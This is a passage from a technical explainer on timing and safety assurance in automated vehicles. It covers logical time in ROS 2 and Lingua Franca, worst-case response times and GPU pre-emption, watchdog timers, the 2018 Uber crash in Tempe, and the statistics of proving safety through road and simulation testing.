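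They also measured the time from a reading by the lidar, a laser distance sensor, to the resulting control signal. After the first five seconds, the average for each run ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 ms in ordinary ROS 2 and from 100.8 to 100.9 ms under Lingua Franca. The longest delays were almost equal, at 101.8 and 102.1 ms. The lidar and the planner each have a timer with a period of 100 ms. In ordinary ROS 2, the offset between the two timers depends on when each node starts, so new data may wait anywhere from almost no time to a full period. Under Lingua Franca, both timers fire at the same logical instant, so the data always arrives just too late for the planner's current round and waits for the next one.

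Lingua Franca therefore made the delay repeatable by making it nearly as long as the worst case in every run. A designer who has to guarantee a car's stopping distance must allow for the worst case anyway. The offset between the timers is configurable, so starting the planner's timer a few milliseconds after the lidar's would presumably remove most of the wait. Ordinary ROS 2 had delays of up to 1,455 ms in the first five seconds, while the nodes were still connecting to each other. The converted program avoids these delays by starting logical time only after all the connections are in place.

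### Waiting for late data or acting without it

Keeping events in order takes time, because a component sometimes has to wait for a message before it can respond. Lee, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems*, describe this as a trade between consistency, which means that components agree on shared information, and availability, which means that they respond promptly. Their CAL theorem relates the two to latency. For a single connection whose sender doesn't itself have to wait, it reduces to

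A = max(0, L − C).

L is the delay before a message arrives, including computing time, network time and clock error. C is the age of the data that the receiver can accept, and A is how long the receiver may have to wait before it responds.

Suppose the car also has a brake pedal, the detector takes 40 ms, and its list takes another 5 ms to reach the brake controller. If the controller must have the list for the same instant before it responds to the pedal, C = 0 and it waits up to 45 ms, during which the car travels about 0.7 m. If it accepts a list that is 45 ms old, it can respond immediately. But if a busy processor raises the detector's time to 120 ms, L becomes 125 ms and the controller must wait 80 ms unless it accepts older data.

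Lee and colleagues analyze a similar system, in which the brakes accept camera results that are 10 ms old and have to respond within 3 ms. That leaves less than 13 ms for image processing, the network and clock error together, which almost certainly rules out processing the images in the cloud. Lee and colleagues recommend that the brakes respond to the pedal without the camera results if those results are late.

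Lee and colleagues argue that when automated vehicles negotiate who may cross a junction, none should enter until all of them agree on the junction's state, so a network failure should leave them standing still. *Maxwait* (Paladino, Li and Lee, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft door with an evacuation slide. When the cockpit sends the command to open the door, a camera checks whether a ramp is in place. If the door opens before the camera's result has disarmed the slide, the slide may inflate onto the ramp. The door should therefore wait indefinitely for that result.

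Paladino and colleagues added a setting called maxwait to Lingua Franca. It lets the programmer choose the longest wait for each component and change it while the program runs. In their emergency braking example, a lidar reports every 50 ms and a radar every 100 ms. When both reports are due, the controller waits up to 50 ms so it can compare them and avoid braking for a false alarm. When only the lidar report is due, the controller doesn't wait.

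A handler for late messages runs only when one arrives, so it does nothing if the network fails completely. Paladino and colleagues solve this with a timer in the receiving component that triggers a check for the expected messages, so the component detects their absence within a bounded time. Choosing how long to wait is still difficult because, as they acknowledge, most practical systems can't guarantee a limit on latency. If the wait is too short, the component will sometimes act on incomplete data.

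### What still varies when the order is fixed

Huang and colleagues prove that ROS 2 programs have only one behaviour for given inputs if each callback reads its inputs at a fixed instant and its outputs appear after a fixed delay, no matter how early the computation finishes. If the engineers set the detector's delay to 60 ms, the list for the frame at 100 ms always appears at 160 ms, and the planner always uses it at 250 ms. They have built this scheme into a simulator, which makes tests repeatable. They leave generating code that behaves the same way on the vehicle's hardware to future work. There, the detector would have to finish within its 60 ms every time.

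A full guarantee for the car had to cover every input, internal choice, order of events and timing. With this kind of coordination, the proof only has to cover every input and internal choice, as long as every computation and message stays within its assumed time limit.

The inputs include the times at which sensor data arrives. Lingua Franca gives an external event a tag from the local clock when the event enters the system. If the planner runs at 150 ms, a radar report that enters at 149 ms affects the planner's decision, while one that enters at 151 ms waits for the next run. Both behaviours are correct under the rules of logical time, and two drives along the same road can easily produce both. Engineers who record the tags can replay either drive in the same order, but they can't make the next drive produce the same tags.

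The learned component's output can also vary between runs. The proof by Huang and colleagues assumes that each callback's output depends only on its inputs and stored state, and a detector whose scores change with the order in which numbers are added may violate that assumption. If rounding makes the detector miss a parked van on one run, the empty list of detections still reaches the planner at the right logical time, and the car does not brake for the van.

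## Deadlines, pre-emption and watchdog timers

Logical time fixes the order of events only if every computation finishes within the time its designer allowed. Finishing on time depends on how long the code takes to run and what else the processor has to do. Engineers can calculate the longest possible delay for conventional code on a simple processor, but the calculation is much less reliable when one of the tasks is a neural network on a graphics processor.

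### Interrupts and priorities

A hardware interrupt is a signal from a device, such as a sensor or a timer, that makes the processor leave its current work. Völp, Alkoudsi and colleagues, in *Defending Event-Triggered Systems against Out-of-Envelope Environments*, describe what happens next:

1. The processor suspends the running task and enters a short routine in the operating system.
2. The routine records the event and may block further signals from the same source for the moment.
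3. The operating system either handles the rest of the event immediately or schedules it for later, like any other task.
4. If the event has made a more urgent task ready, that task runs first and the suspended task resumes afterwards.

Pre-emption means suspending a running task so that a more urgent one can run. In the simplest scheme, each task has a fixed priority, and the processor always runs the highest-priority task that is ready. Tasks that repeat more often usually get higher priorities.

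### Calculating the longest response time

*Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* distinguishes worst-case execution time, which applies to the code itself, from worst-case response time, which applies to the schedule. A task's response time runs from when it becomes ready until it finishes, including any time it spends waiting.

Let C be a task's worst-case execution time, and let Cⱼ and Tⱼ be the execution time and period of each higher-priority task j. The task's worst-case response time R is the smallest solution of

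R = C + sum of ⌈R ÷ Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ over all higher-priority tasks j.

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. Task j can become ready at most ⌈R ÷ Tⱼ⌉ times during a period of length R, and it runs for up to Cⱼ each time. R appears on both sides of the equation because a longer wait leaves room for more interruptions. An engineer starts with R = C, computes the right-hand side, and repeats with the result until it stops changing.

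Suppose a car runs three tasks on one processor, and its camera and detector are faster than those in the earlier examples. Each task must finish before its next run is due.

| Task | Execution time | Period and deadline | Longest response with pre-emption | Longest response if the detector cannot be pre-empted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake task | 2 ms | 10 ms | 2 ms | 14 ms |
| Planner | 4 ms | 20 ms | 6 ms | 20 ms |
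| Neural detector | 12 ms | 40 ms | 20 ms | 18 ms |

For the detector, the first step gives 12 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 20 ms, because in 12 ms the brake task can run twice and the planner once. Putting 20 into the formula gives 20 again, so the detector finishes within 20 ms and all three tasks meet their deadlines.

The result is sensitive to small errors. If the detector needs 12.1 ms, it is still running at 20 ms, when the brake task and the planner become ready again, and it does not finish until 26.1 ms. But it cannot delay either of those tasks, however long it runs.

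That protection disappears if the detector cannot be pre-empted. If it starts just before the brake task becomes ready, the brake task waits 12 ms, runs for 2 ms and misses its 10 ms deadline by 4 ms. The car travels only 6 cm in those 4 ms, so a single miss may do little harm. But with the 40 ms detector from the earlier examples, the brake task could finish after 42 ms, and four consecutive runs would be late.

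### Pre-empting a neural network

Like the detector that cannot be pre-empted, most neural networks normally run to the end once they have started. Buttazzo (2024), in *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems*, explains that this is because developers built current AI software and accelerators for uses where timing is not critical. An urgent task then has to wait for a less urgent one, which real-time engineers call priority inversion.

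Accelerators are chips, such as GPUs, that perform many similar calculations in parallel. Most of them lack the circuits for pre-emption because their makers use the space and power for computing instead, according to *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Copying data between the main processor's memory and the accelerator's generally can't be interrupted either.

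Software can work around this by giving the accelerator less work at a time. In *Hummingbird*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the kernels of the language model Llama-8B took between 5 microseconds and 7.49 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. An urgent task may have to wait for a long kernel to finish. But a kernel consists of many small blocks of work, and in the networks they examined, 99.999% of the blocks finished within 400 microseconds. Hummingbird launches only some of a kernel's blocks at a time, so an urgent task can take over between launches.

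With Hummingbird, the proportion of urgent tasks that met their time limit was less than 1% lower than when they had the GPU to themselves. However, Hu and colleagues set that limit at the time within which 99% of requests finish on an otherwise idle GPU. One request in a hundred therefore misses the limit even without competing work, which may be acceptable for an online service but not for a system with hard deadlines.

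Buttazzo describes another method, which divides the network into stages of several layers and lets the scheduler switch to another task after each stage. If the 12 ms detector consisted of four equal stages, the brake task would wait at most 3 ms and finish within 5 ms. The method also uses lidar to find objects in the camera image and processes the nearest ones first.

### Why the worst case is hard to find

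The formula gives a true bound only if C is also a true bound. On modern processors, the time an instruction takes depends on what the processor did before, and on a multicore chip it also depends on what the other cores are doing. For example, cores often share a cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) describes how one core can push out data that a task on another core needs, so the task has to fetch it again from slower memory.

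*Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) measured this kind of interference on a task with a 30 ms deadline. The task finished well within the deadline when it ran alone, but often overran when a second task competed for memory, at worst by a factor of about two. Pausing the second task at the right moments brought the first task's times back close to their original values. According to *AC 20-193* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, interference on multicore processors could leave safety-critical aircraft software too little time to finish.

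GPUs are harder to analyse because much of their scheduling is hidden. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, write that users cannot predict the order in which a GPU runs concurrent kernels, and that its priority settings are unreliable. *Mosaic* (2026) adds that GPUs expose too little of their internal state for fine-grained analysis of delays. Even with at most two batches running together, *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (2025) found setups in simulations in which 5% of kernel runs took more than about 1.5 times as long as expected.

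Zhang and colleagues make the order predictable by sorting a network's kernels into groups that fit on the GPU together and forcing the groups to run one after another. They split kernels that are too large for the remaining space. Adding up the longest time for each group gives an upper bound on the whole network's execution time, up to 32.8% lower than the bounds from existing methods. The bound covers a single task on the GPU, and calculating it requires the longest execution time of every kernel.

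The main processor can cause delays too, because it normally starts each run on the GPU. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) timed 50,000 runs of EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier, while other programs kept the computer's memory and disk busy. The median time was 0.83 ms. Even with a processor core reserved for the program that started the runs, the slowest run took about 98 ms longer than the fastest. A car at 15 m/s travels almost 1.5 m in that time.

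Sinha and colleagues at NVIDIA remove the main processor from the loop. The GPU itself checks for new sensor data, runs the network and sends the result. This reduced the gap between the fastest and slowest runs to between 9 and 86 microseconds for the five networks they tested. That is a large improvement, but measuring a maximum doesn't prove that no run will take longer, and competition for memory inside the GPU remains.

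A detector usually performs about the same number of operations on every frame, but a language model takes longer to produce a longer answer. If a model needs 50 ms to process its instructions and 20 ms to generate each token, an answer of 5 tokens takes 150 ms and one of 50 tokens takes 1,050 ms. Engineers can limit the number of tokens, but the limit may cut off the part of the answer that matters.

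*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) sets the deadline for each of three Llama 3 models at the longest time measured in 300 runs of that model. The deadlines are 186 ms for the model with 1 billion weights, 250 ms for 8 billion and 613 ms for 70 billion. If conditions stay the same, a later run has on average a 1 in 301 chance of taking longer than all 300 test runs, so the program needs its Lingua Franca handler for late answers. *SlackDrive* (2026) selects a computing budget for a driving model at each step, but the time a given budget takes still varies with the state of the accelerator.

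Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, argue against designing for a worst case that almost never happens. They specify which missed deadlines the system can tolerate, for example at most three in a row, and calculate how far those misses could push the machine from its intended path. The designer also has to choose what happens after a miss. If the brake controller repeats its last command, a braking car keeps braking, but a car travelling at full speed continues at that speed if the command was issued before a van came into view.

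### Networks that can answer early

Some networks can return a rougher answer when time runs out. In *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)*, Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues (2025) added up to 15 early exits to a version of YOLOv9, a widely used object detector. At an exit, the network lists the objects it has detected, using only the layers it has completed.

Without exits, the network took about 10 ms on an A100 and scored 67.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection accuracy. With 15 exits, the longest wait for the next exit was 2.23 ms, and the complete network scored 67.3. A rearranged version reduced that wait to 1.62 ms and gave better early answers, but its final score was 65.7.

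Interrupting the network on a GPU is still difficult because software cannot cancel kernels already in the queue. The program has to submit the network in pieces and check for a stop signal between them, which slows a complete run. The early answers also improve with time only on average, so an early exit may miss a parked van even if its average score is good.

### When events arrive too fast

The response-time formula assumes that no task becomes ready more often than its period allows. Suppose a faulty sensor in the three-task car raises an interrupt every 20 microseconds, and the processor needs 10 microseconds to record each one, so the interrupts take up half its time. According to the formula, the brake task then takes up to 4 ms to finish and the planner up to 16 ms, so both still meet their deadlines. The detector needs 12 ms of processor time in every 40 but gets only 4, so it can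 complete only about one run in three. If the interrupts came twice as often, none of the three tasks would run.

Völp and colleagues compare two ways to handle unexpected events. A time-triggered system reads its sensors only at fixed times, so a flood of events can't overload it, but it misses a valve that opens and closes between two readings. An event-triggered system responds immediately, but a flood of events can delay its urgent tasks or crash it by filling the memory that holds interrupted work.

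Ignoring all unexpected events is risky because some of them are real warnings. Völp and colleagues give the example of a nuclear reactor in which bubbles in the cooling water make the pressure readings swing rapidly, as happened at Three Mile Island. They propose a limit of n events from each source in any time window of length W. When a source reaches its limit, the operating system blocks that source's interrupts, raises an alarm and sets a timer to unblock them. The device keeps counting events while its interrupts are blocked, so the system can later judge whether the sensor is faulty.

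With a limit of 5 events per 10 ms, the faulty sensor in the car could take only about 0.05 ms out of every 10 ms. The proposal is preliminary, and the processor time needed for the extra bookkeeping has not yet been measured.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that detects when a program has stopped or fallen behind. It works as follows:

1. When the system starts, the counter begins to count down from a set value, preferably using its own clock.
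2. Each time the program completes its work, it resets the counter to the starting value.
3. If the program hangs or runs late, the reset does not come and the counter reaches zero.
4. The hardware then restarts the processor or signals another part of the machine, which may stop the system or switch to a verified controller.

A watchdog's starting value has to allow for normal variation. In the three-task car, the detector starts a run every 40 ms and finishes within 20 ms, so consecutive results are never more than 60 ms apart. A watchdog set to 60 ms would not go off during normal operation. If the detector hangs immediately after a reset, the car travels 0.9 m before the watchdog reacts.

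The software should reset the watchdog only after the detector has delivered a new list. If a periodic timer routine does the reset, the resets continue even when the detector has hung, because the routine interrupts whatever is running.

A watchdog detects missing or late output, but it does not check whether the output is correct. If the detector returns an empty list every 40 ms while a van blocks the road, the watchdog never goes off. Based on a controlled experiment on shared hardware, *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) similarly treats the stability of a network's output and the reliability of its timing as independent properties. It proposes that manufacturers of medical software measure both before sale.

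### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A machine can also decide too late even when all its parts deliver results regularly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's recorded data to reconstruct how it had detected and classified her.

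| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
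| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system normally used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. But whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded those positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. When a classification lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would continue along that lane.

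At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the situation counted as an emergency because avoiding her would have required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The system then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

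With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Its design did not allow maximum braking only to make a crash less severe. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

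The recorded speeds and distances allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact. It needed about 42 m to stop within the system's own braking limits, so a correct prediction then could have prevented the collision if braking had begun almost immediately. At 1.2 seconds, the car was only about 22 m away, and braking within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h.

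The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. A watchdog that checked only for regular output would probably not have intervened, because new classifications continued to arrive. A deadline for the whole chain from first detection to braking would have covered the delay, but someone would have had to decide when to start timing, because the woman was not in the car's path at first.

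The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators and linked the operator's long distraction to the company's inadequate safety culture. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid a collision. The company also put a second operator back in its test cars.

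## How much safety testing can demonstrate

A software change like the ones Uber made after the Tempe crash needs testing before the car returns to the road, but tests can cover only a tiny part of what the car might encounter. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers of 8 bits each, so it has about 10 to the power of 7,398 possible values. The order of the frames, the timing of the software and any variation inside the detector add more possibilities. Testers can therefore test only a sample and must use statistics to draw conclusions about the rest.

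### The failure-free bound

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials, and the system fails each one with the same unknown probability p. All n trials succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of successes is unlikely, so such a run is evidence that p is small. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the tester needs enough trials to make a lucky run improbable:

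(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The tester therefore needs roughly

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

trials without a failure. To show that the car hits a stalled van in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, it has to pass about 3,000 encounters. For 1 in a million, it has to pass 3 million. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 ÷ p, and two failures raise it to about 6.3 ÷ p.

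As Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record of this length would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean that the system is safe enough with 95% probability. To claim that, the tester also has to state how likely the system was to be safe enough before the tests began.

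### Testing for extreme reliability

Developers of aircraft controls and other life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for failure probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to confirm such a figure. If the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ over 10 hours, the average time to the first failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10 copies at once would take about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would still take 114 years. According to Butler and Finelli, the cost of such systems rarely allows testing more than 10 copies.

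Those times are only the average wait for one failure. Under the failure-free bound, testing must last three times as long to support a claim at 95% confidence, so the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure.

Developers normally repair faults as they find them during testing, and failures usually become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends the curve to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. In theory, this could save testing time, because developers would not have to test the final version from the beginning.

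Butler and Finelli tried the method on data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as developers removed the first six faults. A flight controller that reads its sensors 10 times a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the 10⁻⁹ target. The fitted curve reaches that level after developers remove 23 faults. The 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at a tenth of a second per input, finding that fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs, the estimates range from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the curve remains accurate far beyond the data.

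Faster testing helps only systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the test programme shrinks to 1.32 years. A flight controller or a car's vision system receives inputs many times a second, so there is little idle time to skip. Testers also have to check whether each answer was correct, which can take longer than the system took to produce it.

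### Fatality-free miles

Car crashes are common enough that demonstrating safety takes less testing, though still a very large amount. In 2013, the US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, used the failure-free bound to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate a rate at least as low. At 95% confidence, the distance is 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles.

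The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers know about the car before road testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues include this knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution, so in the conservative version they state only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than human drivers". The calculation then uses whichever distribution consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the final claim.

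Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε. In the worst distribution for a failure-free record, a share θ of the probability lies exactly at ε. The remainder lies just above p, the rate the assessor wants to rule out, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. For small rates, the required distance is approximately

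n = ln[C(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − C)θ)] ÷ (p − ε).

With p at the human rate, ε at a hundredth of it and C at 95%, the distance depends strongly on θ:

| Initial confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The 10% and 90% figures come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two follow from the formula. An undecided assessor needs about as many miles as in the RAND calculation, while one who is already 95% confident of the stronger claim needs none, because that belief alone supports the conclusion.

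The reduction from 275 to 69 million miles therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning could justify it, for example one that brings the car to a safe stop and is simple enough to verify conventionally. The belief also limits what testing can add, because if the assessor has no grounds for a target below ε, no number of clean miles will support a claim below ε.

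### What robotaxi records establish

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven almost as far as the RAND calculation requires. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police data on human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
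|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

These are the company's own figures, but an independent comparison points the same way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined Waymo's first 50 million or so driverless miles for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers. During the study period (2021 to 2024), companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the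 police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. In the same areas, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. A car as dangerous as a human driver would therefore have had about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

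The longer record includes at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. A car no safer than that would have a probability of about 2% of having at most one, and about 6% of having at most two, so with one more death the result would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. At the lower national rate in the RAND calculation, even a single death over that distance would be unsurprising for a car as dangerous as a human driver. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

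The comparison also has limits that more miles would not remove. Average human driving includes drunk, distracted and aggressive driving, so Teoh and colleagues stress that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a car safe. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the study's 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to new locations or other companies. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, 2026).

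A fleet can also have a low average crash rate even though every car shares a specific fault. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can understate unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). If a detector misses one kind of trailer, for instance, the fleet's crash rate may barely change, but each car will be dangerous near such a trailer. Waymo presents its crash data as a check after deployment. To decide whether a release is safe enough to deploy, it relies on a separate safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence from several methods.

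### When the assumptions fail

The failure-free bound is valid only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, the test conditions match real use, and the tester recognises every failure. Road tests of a learned component can violate all four assumptions.

Consecutive camera frames are far from independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that failures often cluster, because a system's inputs tend to stay for a while in a region where it fails. They use a model with two quantities, the overall failure probability p and the probability λ that one failure leads straight to another. In this model, the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence is roughly

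n ≈ 3 ÷ (p(1 − λ)).

To show that the detector fails on no more than 1 frame in a million, the tester needs 3 million clean frames if failures are independent, or about 83 hours of camera footage. If λ is 0.8, failures come in bursts of five frames on average, and the tester needs about 417 hours. Counting frames instead of bursts would make the evidence look five times stronger than it is.

When test results may not be independent, a long run of tests without failures can eventually reduce confidence in a system. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor starts with 75% confidence that a system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000 and wants to show that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. As failure-free tests accumulate, the justified confidence rises at first but eventually falls. A very long run without failures could mean that the system is reliable, but it could also mean that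 the tests are all too easy or that the checking program never detects failures. More tests of the same kind can't rule out those explanations. In a similar example with automated cars, a few failures followed by many successes allow confidence to grow again, because the mixed results rule out the possibility that every trial must have the same result.

Software updates violate the assumption of an unchanged system. Waymo approves each software release separately, but it publishes its crash comparisons by location, outcome and crash type, so they don't show how far the current release has driven. If every update restarted the mileage count, few releases would reach a useful total. Clubic reports that Waymo added about 50 million miles after its previous update at the end of March 2026. At 50 million miles a quarter, one unchanged release would need more than 16 months to cover 275 million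 miles.

Discarding all the earlier miles may be too strict, since most updates change only part of the system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, treat the failure rates before and after a major change as two unknown quantities. The assessor then states how the two are likely to relate, for example how confident the developers are that the new version is no worse. Old miles can then count as evidence about the new software, but only as far as that belief is justified. The belief is hard to justify for a retrained detector because, as an earlier example showed, training it to recognise trailers better can also change its scores for vans.

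The mixture of test conditions matters because the failure rate is an average. Suppose the car fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters at night and 1 in a million by day. If 10% of the tests take place at night, the overall rate is about 11 per million. If customers do 40% of their driving at night, the rate rises to about 41 per million without any change to the car. Statisticians call the mixture of inputs in real use the operational profile. A tester can't convert test results into a failure rate for real use without knowing this profile.

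Test data may omit some conditions entirely. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so its record cannot support a claim about driving in snow. Its human benchmark also excludes freeways. In May 2026, the company paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction zones, although the same news report on Phoenix found no crashes there related to freeway construction. The company had evidently found a problem by other means before it appeared in those crash data.

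The last assumption is that the check on each trial catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the tester needs twice as many clean trials to support the same claim. Missed failures are rarely random, however. For the obstacle detector, the check may compare its output with labels that people have drawn on recorded frames. If low sun hides a van from both the people and the network, the test records an empty list as correct.

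### Repeated runs and variable simulators

A test of a non-deterministic car samples both the situation on the road and whatever varies inside the car. If a saved scenario fails in 5% of runs, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem. After a repair, an engineer reruns the scenario to see whether the fault is gone. By the failure-free bound, the engineer needs 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the scenario now fails less than 5% of the time, and 299 to show less than 1%. Testing 1,000 scenarios against the 1% limit takes 299,000 runs.

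Repeating scenarios is less useful for estimating the overall failure rate. If the tester draws scenarios at random from real driving, one run of each is enough, because each run samples both driving conditions and the system's internal variation. The internal variation during testing still has to match real use, including the load on the computer, which strongly affected how often the message-order fault in Autoware.Auto appeared.

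Simulators can vary between runs for the same reasons as cars. A driving simulator exchanges messages with the software under test, and the order and timing of those messages may change from run to run. In the Autoware reference system, the average delay from sensor to control signal varied by up to 85 ms between runs, which would make a simulated car at 15 m/s stop at points up to 1.3 m apart. If the car normally stops 1 m short of a van, the same test could pass on one run and fail on the next.

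A developer can reduce this variation by pausing the simulated clock until each component has finished its work. Tests then become much more repeatable, but they no longer detect failures caused by late results. To find those failures, a tester has to let the clock run and repeat the scenario.

Even a perfectly repeatable simulator may not match real driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing failure rates in simulation and on the road. It divides the difference between them into random error in the simulated sample, random error in the road sample and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first.

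In one worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 2.25%. The tester requires 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to only 91%. After the developers improve the simulator, 2,000 new runs produce 58 near misses, and the simulator narrowly meets the requirement.

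The tester can then run 50,000 simulations and obtain a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies only to the simulator's rate. The simulator's bias could be much larger than the interval's width of 0.29 percentage points, since the check allowed a difference of up to 2 points.

Near misses are frequent enough for this comparison, but deaths are not. A sample of 500 road scenarios would almost certainly contain no deaths, and a simulator that never produced one would match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues therefore also want evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models. They note that similar failure rates can come from entirely different failures.

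### Scenario-based testing and rare events

Most miles are uneventful, so the industry prefers to test situations that are likely to cause trouble. In scenario-based testing, engineers first describe a type of situation, such as a stalled van beyond a bend, with ranges for the car's speed, the van's position and the lighting. They then choose specific values and run the scenario in a simulator, on a test track or on the road. This lets them examine hundreds of encounters that a car might meet only once in millions of miles.

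Zhao and colleagues compare this with mile-based testing, which samples situations as they occur in ordinary driving. Their model contains a single fault that causes a failure in a randomly chosen scenario with probability q. Developers remove the fault completely if any test exposes it. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is

q(1 − q)ᵗ.

If the engineers instead divide the possible situations into types and run tᵢ tests of type i, each of which exposes the fault with probability dᵢ, the expected failure probability is

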